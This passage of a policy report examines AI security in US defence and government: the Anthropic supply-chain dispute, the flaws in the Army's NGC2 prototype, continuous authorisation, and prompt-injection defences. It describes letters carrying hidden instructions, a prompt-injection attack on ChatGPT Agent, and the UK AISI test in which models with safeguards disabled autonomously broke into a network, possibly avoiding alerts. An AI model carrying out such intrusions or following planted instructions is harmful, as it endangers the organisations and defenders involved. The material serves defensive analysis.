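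In October the department also issued standard contract wording on "unbiased AI" to carry out a presidential order on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that suppliers must answer a written complaint about an output within 15 business days, and that the department can treat failure to correct it as a breach of a material term. The same mechanism would work for security defects, but three weeks is far too long to wait during an attack.

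In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would add reporting duties for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department of Defense (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

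The bill would give a company 72 hours to report a national security incident such as the theft of model weights. The company would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, counted from when it discovers that the issue is material. That wording could let the company decide when the seven days begin. The threshold would also exempt smaller suppliers, including an integrator with a modest contract to connect a model to very sensitive files.

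### Who may switch off or alter a model?

In June 2026 President Trump told the defence and intelligence agencies to use contract clauses "or other means" to keep suppliers from interfering with the AI that troops depend on. Under his *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11), no company or adversary should be able to prevent the use of such a system, disable it, degrade it, or "materially modify [it] without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

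The last words allow updates that the government has approved, but the law firm summary published by Mondaq omits them. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

NSPM-11 concerns what a supplier is able to do, which a contract clause alone cannot control. A company that promises not to switch off a service running on its own servers can still do so, and the buyer can only terminate the contract or sue afterwards. To remove that ability, the government has to run its own copy of the model on machines the supplier cannot access. It then has to protect the weights from theft and needs the staff and computers to run the model.

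### The dispute over Anthropic

Three months before the memorandum, a dispute about a supplier's power over its model had led to a lawsuit. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model as a condition for putting it on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in early March Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

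The Pentagon argues on security grounds that a military force cannot depend on a supplier that might hold back at a critical moment. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for an exception to the two restrictions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

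On security, Anthropic argues that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the department's prompts. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the department test before the department puts it into service. The company said it kept the two restrictions because of what Claude could and could not do reliably, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

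The courts have reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August the district court in California set aside the designation under the law that requires a risk from an "adversary". It noted that the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

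On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority read it as requiring no bad motive. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that this reading lets the government designate any contractor that enforces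 restrictions the government dislikes.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore remains in force, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court appears not to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably grant the request.

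The two rulings differ less on the technical facts than in their results. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticises the appeals court, says the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority relied instead on the company's control of training and on updates it might supply later.

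A buyer's own tests may not reveal an unwelcome restriction before the model is in service. Tests cover only a sample of situations, and NIST officials told GAO that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet. The California court noted, however, that the Pentagon's record contained no explanation of why such tests would be insufficient. A model can also refuse requests unexpectedly without anyone having planned it. In 2025 the US public health agency CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. A buyer faces this uncertainty with every supplier, because each one decides how its model is trained.

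### The power to repair is also a power to interfere

A supplier that can fix a model remotely can usually also change or withdraw it. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot on its own servers. With the same access, it could have switched features off or made Copilot refuse certain questions.

An agency with its own frozen copy avoids that risk but has to wait for repairs. Suppose a supplier develops a new model that resists a known jailbreak, and the agency takes 60 days to test and install it. The old model stays exposed during that time, and the method may already be public. If the supplier stops making new versions for that customer, the weakness is permanent.

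The appeals court's reasoning worsens this conflict. Under it, as National Law Review points out, a company that can send out software updates, or cut off a customer who doesn't pay, might also count as a supply-chain risk. If companies responded by giving up the ability to update, their customers would be less secure against third parties.

A contract can reduce the conflict by setting separate rules for each kind of intervention by the supplier. The housing ministry could let its supplier repair filters, link handling and other software around the model immediately, provided the supplier gives notice the same day and the change can be reversed. The supplier would need the ministry's approval to introduce a new model. It could suspend a single account that a thief seems to be using, but would have to give six months' notice before withdrawing the whole service. The tender documents would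 list any restrictions on use, with examples of requests the model refuses, so that the ministry could test the restrictions before signing. An army would want stricter limits on suspension, because losing access to an account during combat can be as dangerous as having it stolen.

### Terms available to British and European buyers

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) recommends that developers treat a major model update as a new version that needs fresh security testing, and that they help the organisations that run AI systems assess the change, for instance through early access. The code is voluntary, but a ministry can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

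In the EU, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI, which it revised in March 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses turn many of the AI Act's requirements, including those on logs, documentation and cybersecurity, into promises from the supplier to the buyer. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers have to settle matters such as liability and payment elsewhere in the contract. A city that adopts them now can have protection similar to the Act's about a year before the Act's duties begin. Armed forces, which the Act mostly exempts, could use them too.

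GSA's clause applies by default to the purchases it covers, whereas British and European officials must choose to use their own clauses and then persuade the supplier to accept them. These officials often have much less bargaining power than US federal buyers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, an amount few cities could offer. Smaller public bodies can buy jointly, or make the terms a condition of the tender so that suppliers must accept them to compete.

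## Does fielding AI quickly weaken its security?

A contract that lets a ministry test each new model before using it also delays the model's introduction. Defence officials and their critics disagree about whether such delays make an organisation safer. Fast approval puts software into service before anyone has looked hard for its flaws, but while staff wait for a slower approval, they keep using old software whose flaws attackers may already know.

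### The case for speed and its critics

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, made speed the main goal of its AI work in a strategy memorandum of 9 January. Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also says the department must remove "blockers" in areas that include authorisations to operate, testing and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll likewise said in July that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough".

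Hegseth and Driscoll argue mainly that the side that acts faster wins. In *Outpaced*, a paper for CSET, Carroll (2026) argues that slow approval also harms security. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that, in their view, faulty software had led to civilian deaths while critical fixes sat "on the shelf" awaiting authorisation. Carroll adds that assessors rarely understand the technology, the threats, the mission and the rules all at once, so much of their work is "compliance theater". The officer's account is one person's recollection, and Carroll found no baseline data on how long authorisations take, overall or at any stage. The harm from delay is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it.

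Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the department for rewarding the rate of adoption over reliability or performance when it measures success. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions. But none of the measures in the public memorandum concerns security.

Congress has been more cautious. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that the December 2025 defence act requires a framework for assessing major AI systems, including testing procedures and security requirements. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this requirement, but the Pentagon writes the framework, and Kraus expects that it may apply the framework less cautiously than the text suggests. Kraus sees Congress and the Pentagon as largely in agreement on cybersecurity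 itself.

The two sides often have different kinds of change in mind. A repair to a known flaw is more useful the sooner it arrives. A new function, data source or group of users usually doesn't improve security, and it can give attackers a new way in. An organisation can therefore make repairs quickly and take more time over additions, although a single update often contains both.

### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform

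Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army system with the tablet login that commanders had redesigned. It combines data from soldiers, vehicles and sensors, and runs planning, targeting and AI applications on that data. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) reports that a team led by the defence company Anduril won $99.6 million on 18 July 2025 to build a prototype within 11 months for the 4th Infantry Division. Danielle Moyer, a senior contracting official, praised the method as "completely non-traditional" and "unbureaucratic".

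Eight weeks later the division used the prototype in live-fire training, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*. Soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions, and Anduril said they were much faster than crews on the old system. *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, dates the exercise to 15 September.

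Ten days before that, and only seven weeks after the award, the prototype's authorising official, Gabriele Chiulli, had written a memorandum criticising its security. According to Stone's Reuters report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Chiulli concluded that an adversary was likely to gain lasting access without anyone noticing, so the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli's explanation that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or a process.

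Each of the main flaws had a technical and an organisational side:

| Flaw | Technical side | Organisational side |
|---|---|---|
| Any authorised user could open every application and all data | The software did not limit access by role or clearance | The programme gave people access before those limits existed |
| Nobody could trace what users did | The system kept no log of their actions | The programme let people use it without a log |
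| Outside companies' applications ran on the platform unassessed | One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others had over 200 each that still needed assessment | The programme admitted applications before the Army had checked their security |

All of these flaws would remain if ordinary programs replaced the models, so the case is evidence about hurried software in general rather than AI in particular. AI could still make the consequences worse, because a search assistant on a platform without access limits would help any user find secrets.

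Anduril told Reuters that the memorandum was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. This can be true without contradicting Chiulli, who assessed the whole system, including other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said on 3 October that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought just one application still had vulnerabilities. He also thought streamlined procedures had helped the Army find the flaws quickly (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

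Both sides of the debate can cite this history. An authorising official examined the prototype early and wrote bluntly about it, and by the Army's account repairs followed quickly. But the platform already had users and unassessed applications when Chiulli wrote. Without logs, the Army could not reliably find out, even after the repairs, whether anyone had misused their access during those weeks.

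By the summer of 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the platform's defences during the previous year's tests. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The officer who described the quarantine did not say what they found, so the behaviour may have been an intrusion or a false alarm. If the officials' account is complete, the Army has corrected much of what Chiulli criticised.

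DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) is based on a reporter's four days at the July exercise of about 10,000 soldiers in the Mojave Desert. Soldiers complained of overheating equipment, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data they needed. Some cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. These are reliability faults, but a tablet that keeps losing its connection may also receive security updates and stop orders late. The Army nevertheless announced that it would supply NGC2 to more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps.

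Outsiders cannot verify the most important claims because the Army has not published a list of the repairs, the results of Cyber Command's assessments or the number of flaws still open. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that Army testers saw progress across the platform in early 2026 but still listed a vulnerability review among the subjects for future tests. GAO itself audited the schedule and the costs. An independent team could repeat Chiulli's checks and publish the number of remaining flaws without describing them in enough detail to help an attacker.

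### One-time and continuous authorisation

Traditionally, the system's owner works out how much harm a breach would do, then selects security controls and puts them in place. Assessors check the controls, and the authorising official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Carroll stresses that the decision covers a particular mission and its people and procedures, so another unit that wants the same software for a different mission needs a separate authorisation. In Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026), Garciga describes an 80-page document for each system.

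The owner is supposed to keep monitoring the system afterwards, but the Department of Defense acknowledged in *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) that this step falls short. When the Pentagon replaced its wider risk framework in September 2025, officials told Breaking Defense (2025) that static checklists had left systems vulnerable and slowed the delivery of secure ones.

Continuous authorisation lets developers release updates without a new approval each time. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* sets out how it works:

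1. The system must already have an ordinary authorisation, with no finding rated "high" or "very high".
2. Developers send every change through an approved pipeline, a chain of tools that scans the code, lists its components and stops a release that fails a check.
3. Monitoring tools show the authorising official the state of the system in close to real time and raise an alert when a risk passes an agreed threshold.
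4. Qualified outsiders try to break in within 90 days and then once a year.
5. If the risk becomes too great, the security chief can withdraw the privilege, and the system can go back to its ordinary authorisation.

Continuous authorisation has no expiry date. The Department of the Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) also requires automatic defences that officials have approved in advance, and keeps the authorising official responsible for meeting the conditions. NGC2, as Chiulli described it, could hardly have passed the first step. Continuous authorisation is therefore stricter at the start than its reputation as a short cut suggests. But it needs engineers and constant monitoring, which a small country's army or a city council may not be able to afford.

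In April 2026 the Army had four platforms with continuous authorisation. On one platform, a delivery that would normally have taken 30 to 45 days took about a week, and the number of projects under way at once rose from two to 23. Another platform releases code for cyber defence every day with little human review. These figures come from Garciga, who led the change, and they measure output, not security.

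To judge the effect on security, the Army would also have to count new flaws. Suppose ten serious flaws are found in a system each year. If each repair takes 38 days, the flaws stay open for a combined 380 days. Seven-day repairs would cut that to 70, saving 310 days. But if the faster releases introduce five additional flaws, and each goes unnoticed for 60 days, they add 300 days and cancel nearly all of the benefit.

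### When the model changes

A one-time authorisation is based on the system that the assessors examined. If the supplier replaces the model a month later, the authorisation may remain formally valid even though its tests no longer apply, and the authorising official may not learn of a new weakness before the next review.

Continuous authorisation can miss the same change for a different reason. Its scanners look for mistakes in code, whereas a trained model is a large file of numbers, or a service on another company's computers. A component list may record that the version has changed, but not how the new one behaves. The Defense Department's criteria for monitoring, active defence and the software supply chain concern programs, settings and networks, so a new model could pass all of these checks and still be easier to deceive than the one it replaced.

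The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) acknowledges that AI systems may keep changing during operation as people add data or models. It recommends reviewing the information a system outputs at least whenever the system needs re-authorisation. Under continuous authorisation, which never expires, re-authorisation might not happen. The guide also asks organisations to apply it in their annual review of security controls, but under Hegseth's 30-day rule, GenAI.mil could change models 12 times between reviews if its three suppliers each release four a year. Organisations may also choose which of the guide's measures to apply.

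An agency can close much of this gap by adding tests of how models behave to the pipeline. The housing ministry could keep 500 letters with hidden instructions and give them to every new model before release. If the current model follows the instructions in 10 of them and the new one does so in 40, the pipeline blocks the new model until someone has investigated. The test might take an afternoon, which fits easily into 30 days. The ministry would have to keep adding letters with new tricks, because attackers will not limit themselves to those already in its collection.

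Carroll proposes having AI agents attack each system continuously throughout its life. Officials could use the results to see which flaws matter most, but a central collection of those results would also be valuable to a spy. Carroll rejects a proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, to drop pre-authorisation checks altogether, because no financial penalty can undo a leak of sensitive data.

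### Fewer people to check the claims

While the Pentagon was speeding up, it cut the office that oversees tests of whether its weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to eliminate functions not required by law and reduce its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that this reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list.

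Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They expected a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of its secure workspace. GAO did find that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Its evidence on the risks comes largely from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, but their complaint about workload is easy to believe. In June 2026 the office was still analysing whether it had enough staff.

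The staff also worried that the armed services might avoid some tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and proven technology. The Army is using this route for some NGC2 equipment and a separate route for software. That does not mean it has avoided any test, but the Army's own testers wrote the evaluations of NGC2 that GAO examined, and Army officials make most of the public claims about its security. A weaker central test office leaves fewer people with both the access and the independence to dispute those evaluations and claims.

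### Code written by AI

AI coding tools speed up the writing of software, the stage before approval. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September. The instruction encourages the use of AI but treats AI-written code as "unverified input". Developers must review and test it as rigorously as code written by hand, and they remain accountable for it. A person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Developers also need training in the kinds of flaws that AI tools commonly produce.

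The instruction makes one piece of advice in the AI risk guide mandatory. According to MeriTalk, teams that write the department's proprietary software may use only AI tools developed with the guide's requirements, though the guide otherwise leaves organisations to choose.

Human approval depends on someone recognising which changes are critical. A change to how a program reads dates looks harmless, but it could keep an expired login working. An agency could reduce this problem by listing in advance the files that handle access, encryption and payments, and having the pipeline hold every change to them for approval.

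Reviewers also need enough time. Suppose an AI tool raises a team's output from 4,000 to 20,000 lines of code a week. At 400 lines an hour, review then takes 50 hours a week instead of 10. Without more reviewers, the team must either release less code than it can write or let reviewers skim. The Army's daily releases of cyber defence code will test the rule, because such code is presumably critical to security. If AI writes part of it, "little human review" may no longer be enough.

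### Maintenance after fielding

Fielding a system quickly also means having to maintain it sooner. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University called AI maintenance a major and often overlooked risk. An AI system needs continuous updates, and somebody has to clean and organise the new data. Cummings also warned against assuming that a system will work in a new setting. She gave the example of the self-driving car company Cruise, which expanded in San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses.

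NGC2 faces a similar change of environment, since its largest test took place in a desert and I Corps concentrates on the Pacific. Heat may be less of a problem there, but the maps, sensors and allied networks will differ. Settings and access rules that suited the 4th Infantry Division may be wrong for a headquarters that shares data with other countries.

The workload will grow with each new unit. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. If each of 40 applications needs two urgent repairs a year, the Army will have to test and distribute 80 a year, more than one a week. These repairs will have to reach 15 formations that may not all run the same software. The Army also intends to keep adding and dropping vendors. When a vendor leaves, the Army will have to remove the vendor's application from every tablet or have someone else take over the repairs.

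GAO found that the Army had no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost, although it had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2026 alone. Officials wanted to finish planning and learn from the prototypes first, and the Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendation to produce a preliminary estimate. Until that estimate exists, nobody can tell whether the budget will cover repairs as well as new units. If money runs short, the Army may be tempted to cut maintenance because the effects take longer to show than a missed delivery. The Army also plans to replace some older equipment over 30 months, so units will gradually lose the systems they could fall back on. At the July exercise, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps beside their new tablets.

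A ministry has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its document assistant searches a folder of circulars, and someone has to remove the ones that no longer apply and check that nobody has added a forged one. This work is easy to forget once the launch team has moved on. Before the launch, the ministry could name the person responsible and set aside the money. It could also have the assistant's permission to operate lapse each year unless that person confirms the work is done.

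## Do organisational measures matter as much as technical ones?

Kerschbaum and Dachs claim that organisational conditions can influence AI security just as strongly as technical ones. If they are right, a ministry with a fixed budget that has to choose between paying someone to look after its AI assistant's documents and buying a better filter should find the two options fairly evenly matched.

### A filter and a reviewer

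Suppose ten letters with hidden instructions reach the housing ministry's assistant in a year. A filter stops 90% of them, and the official who reviews the assistant's output catches 10% of the rest. The expected number of successful attacks is

10 × (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.9

The ministry can improve the filter, improve the reviewer, or take away the assistant's ability to send data out. The last column of the table assumes that each letter succeeds or fails independently of the others.

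| | Successful attacks per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 90%, reviewer 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| Filter 95%, reviewer 10% | 0.45 | 37% |
| Filter 90%, reviewer 55% | 0.45 | 37% |
| Assistant cannot send data out | No data theft by that route | 0% for such theft |

The ministry can halve the number of successful attacks by halving the share that either the filter or the reviewer misses. The filter's miss rate would have to fall from 10% to 5%, or the reviewer's from 90% to 45%. The better investment is whichever rate is cheaper to halve. A hurried reviewer has plenty of room to improve, but training alone may not be enough, since phishing training had so little effect in the San Diego trial.

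Removing the ability to send data stops theft by that route even if the filter and the reviewer miss everything. But hidden instructions can still falsify a summary, so the ministry also needs the filter and the reviewer.

There is no single correct way to divide the credit between the filter and the reviewer. With neither in place, all ten attacks succeed. The reviewer prevents one of them when working alone, but only 0.1 when working behind the filter. Better technology in front of a human check leaves fewer attacks for the check to stop.

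The formula also holds only if the reviewer catches the same share of attacks whether or not the filter has already removed some, which is often not the case. Suppose nine of the ten letters are crude and one is subtle, and the filter stops only the crude ones. If the reviewer can also spot only crude attacks, the subtle letter succeeds every year. Training might then raise the reviewer's score on a test full of crude examples from 10% to 55% without preventing any attacks.

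A reviewer can do much better by checking something the filter cannot check, for instance by phoning applicants about changed bank details. The ministry should therefore test its reviewers on letters that have already passed the filter.

### Records of how breaches begin

The US telecoms company Verizon combined records from police forces, insurers, forensic firms and others for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. People played an unintentional part in 62% of the breaches, which seems at first to favour organisational measures. In 31%, up from 20% a year earlier, attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability.

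The two groups overlap, and the 31% is calculated from a different base, which excludes breaches that began with a mistake or misuse. The figures therefore do not show that people matter twice as much as software.

Verizon's human share also includes the abuse of login details, such as stolen passwords. Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024) leaves this out and explains the share as errors by insiders and people falling for deception. In the 2025 edition of Verizon's report, login abuse was the largest component at 32%, ahead of deception at 23% and errors at 14%, according to the security company DomainTools. Better login technology can make a stolen password useless, so part of the human share has a technical remedy.

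Even when a vulnerability is technical, someone in the organisation has to install the repair. Verizon examined vulnerabilities that the US agency CISA lists as already under attack. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to repair, up from 11, so a heavier workload probably explains part of the decline.

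The share of breaches that involve people is a poor guide to which defences work, because it leaves out the attacks that technical controls stop. Suppose attackers try 100 software exploits and 100 deceptions, and technical controls stop 90 of the exploits and 40 of the deceptions. Of the 70 attacks that succeed, 60 (86%) involve deceived people. If faster patching then stops five more exploits, the human share rises to 92%, even though people are deceived no more often than before.

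Verizon's figures for public administration are more relevant to a ministry. People played an unintentional part in 69% of the sector's 2,410 breaches, and attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 40%. Insiders were responsible for 44%, compared with 12% across all sectors. Errors made up 31% of the sector's breaches, and in 88% of those errors someone sent a letter, email or form to the wrong person, so roughly a quarter of the recorded breaches were misdirected messages. Software that takes the address from the case file would prevent many of them.

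Verizon urges caution about its government data. Only a few contributors supply it, and public bodies often have to report kinds of incident that companies can keep private. Governments may therefore look more careless than they are.

British evidence also points to basic failings. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a trade association's summary of the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) annual review for 2026, reports that most successful attacks among 337 incidents exploited familiar weaknesses. Even intruders linked to foreign states often used vulnerabilities that victims had not patched in time, although patches were available. The NCSC had also seen attackers use AI, but had not seen this create a new class of attack.

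Few researchers have directly compared the effects of different defences. Woods and Seymour (2023) reviewed the studies that had in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, and complained that no authority collects this evidence or ranks security controls by how well they work. Reducing and keeping track of the systems that an attacker can reach consistently came first, and patching quickly came second. Both need technical tools and somebody with the time and authority to use them, so the ranking does not show that either technical or organisational measures matter more.

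### Incidents that involve AI

Attacks on AI systems are much less well documented. Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen anyone circumvent an AI-based system or workflow, and 24 of them (17.3%) had. Only five of the 24, or 3.6% of the whole sample, described a recognisable attack on a model. Six described data breaches, which probably had nothing to do with machine learning. Four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the organisation's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave too little detail to classify.

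Even among the five cases, the two involving self-driving may have been accidents. Another practitioner described something that looked like data poisoning but came from a badly configured filter.

When asked about their most pressing security challenge with AI, the practitioners named ordinary security problems such as access control more often than attacks on models (35 mentions against 21). This suggests that an agency should not neglect ordinary security while defending against attacks on models. But ordinary security is partly technical too, and the practitioners may have mentioned attacks on models less often only because nobody noticed them.

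The survey is also dated, and more recent research has not filled the gap. The small survey by Kakkad and colleagues mainly measured concern, so it cannot provide an incident rate. Verizon reports that unapproved AI use was the third most common non-malicious insider action that data-loss prevention tools detected in 2025, and that its share had quadrupled in a year. However, these are policy breaches, and most may have done no harm.

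The limits of technical defences are better evidence that organisation matters. No available defence reliably stops prompt injection. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 US government testers combined prompt injection with ordinary software flaws in an attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time.

### Controls that work whatever staff do

The argument that technical measures matter more than organisational ones is easiest to make with passkeys, a type of login key. When a user registers with a website, their phone or computer creates a matching pair of keys. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays under the user's control. At each login, the website sends a new challenge and the device signs it with the private key, but only for the web address where the user registered.

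Passkeys do not rely on employees to recognise a fake login page. An employee fooled by a perfect copy has no password to give away, and the device has no key for the false address. Codes sent by text message lack this protection, because an attacker can collect the code through a fake page and use it at once.

In April 2026, the NCSC recommended passkeys as the default login for consumers. It advises organisations to use them where possible and another form of multifactor login elsewhere, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

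An organisation still has to introduce the keys everywhere and disable the older login methods. In one set of cloud data that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account with multifactor login switched off. The figure was only 14% for the data platform Snowflake, whose customers had been the target of a well-known attack campaign the year before, which suggests that organisations can fix this problem when a threat alarms them.

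A criminal may also telephone the help desk, pretend to be an employee with a lost phone and ask for a new key. The technical control then works only if the help desk's procedure prevents the caller from getting one. Verizon found that attackers used live deception of this general kind, by telephone, text or email, to get in in 6% of breaches, including some prominent ransomware cases.

Passkeys do not protect the housing assistant from hidden instructions, because the assistant is already legitimately logged in when it reads the letter. The nearest equivalent protection is to remove the assistant's ability to send data out. Someone decides once to adopt either control, and it then works without anyone's attention, whereas a reviewer has to make the right decision every time.

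### The UK network test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test showing how strong automated attackers have become. The test used AI to attack an ordinary computer network, but it also matters for government AI systems, because an intruder who controls the network may be able to read an assistant's logs, alter the documents it searches or replace the model.

AISI built the simulated network, called Zero Energy, over five months with the security company SpecterOps. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the network's defences included separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on individual machines. Nobody had planted a way in. The models started with access to the network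 but no login details, and had to obtain the stored form of a password that controls the research domain.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

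Several conditions limit what an agency can conclude about its own network:

| Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks | Ordinary customers would have to get past these safeguards first |
| A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers | The models skipped the work of breaking in from outside |
| The network had automatic protection but no security staff | Nobody investigated alerts or cut off the intruder |
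| One Windows defence for login details was off, and the patches predated September 2026 | A well-run network might have been harder to attack |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | A real one has other defences, but also more old equipment and human mistakes |

AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human adviser might improve them. However, the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* warned earlier in 2026 that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own.

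The result counts against relying on technical hardening alone. But it does not show that security staff would have done better, because the network had none. It also provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Haigh points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Much depends on how fast the security team reacts. Haigh considers such attacks detectable but says detection helps only if defenders act in time, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A median run that began at 5.30 in the afternoon would finish at 8.54 the next morning, just before a team working office hours returned. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal waited in a government mailbox for more than twice as long as such a run takes.

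A team of defenders working around the clock would have a real chance, but nobody knows how large. AISI noted in spring 2026 that its earlier simulated networks did not penalise models for actions that would trigger alerts. A model with a reason to avoid triggering alerts might be harder to notice, but it might also need more time, which would help the defenders.

Cheap attacks are also a problem for human defenders. If a monitoring team stops 90% of intrusions, an attacker who tries ten similar departments at $168 each pays $1,680 and has a 65% chance of getting into at least one. Haigh expects openly available models to reach a comparable level during 2027, and anyone who runs such a model can remove its safeguards. He advises patching vulnerabilities within hours on systems that must stay connected to the internet, but the median in Verizon's data is 43 days.

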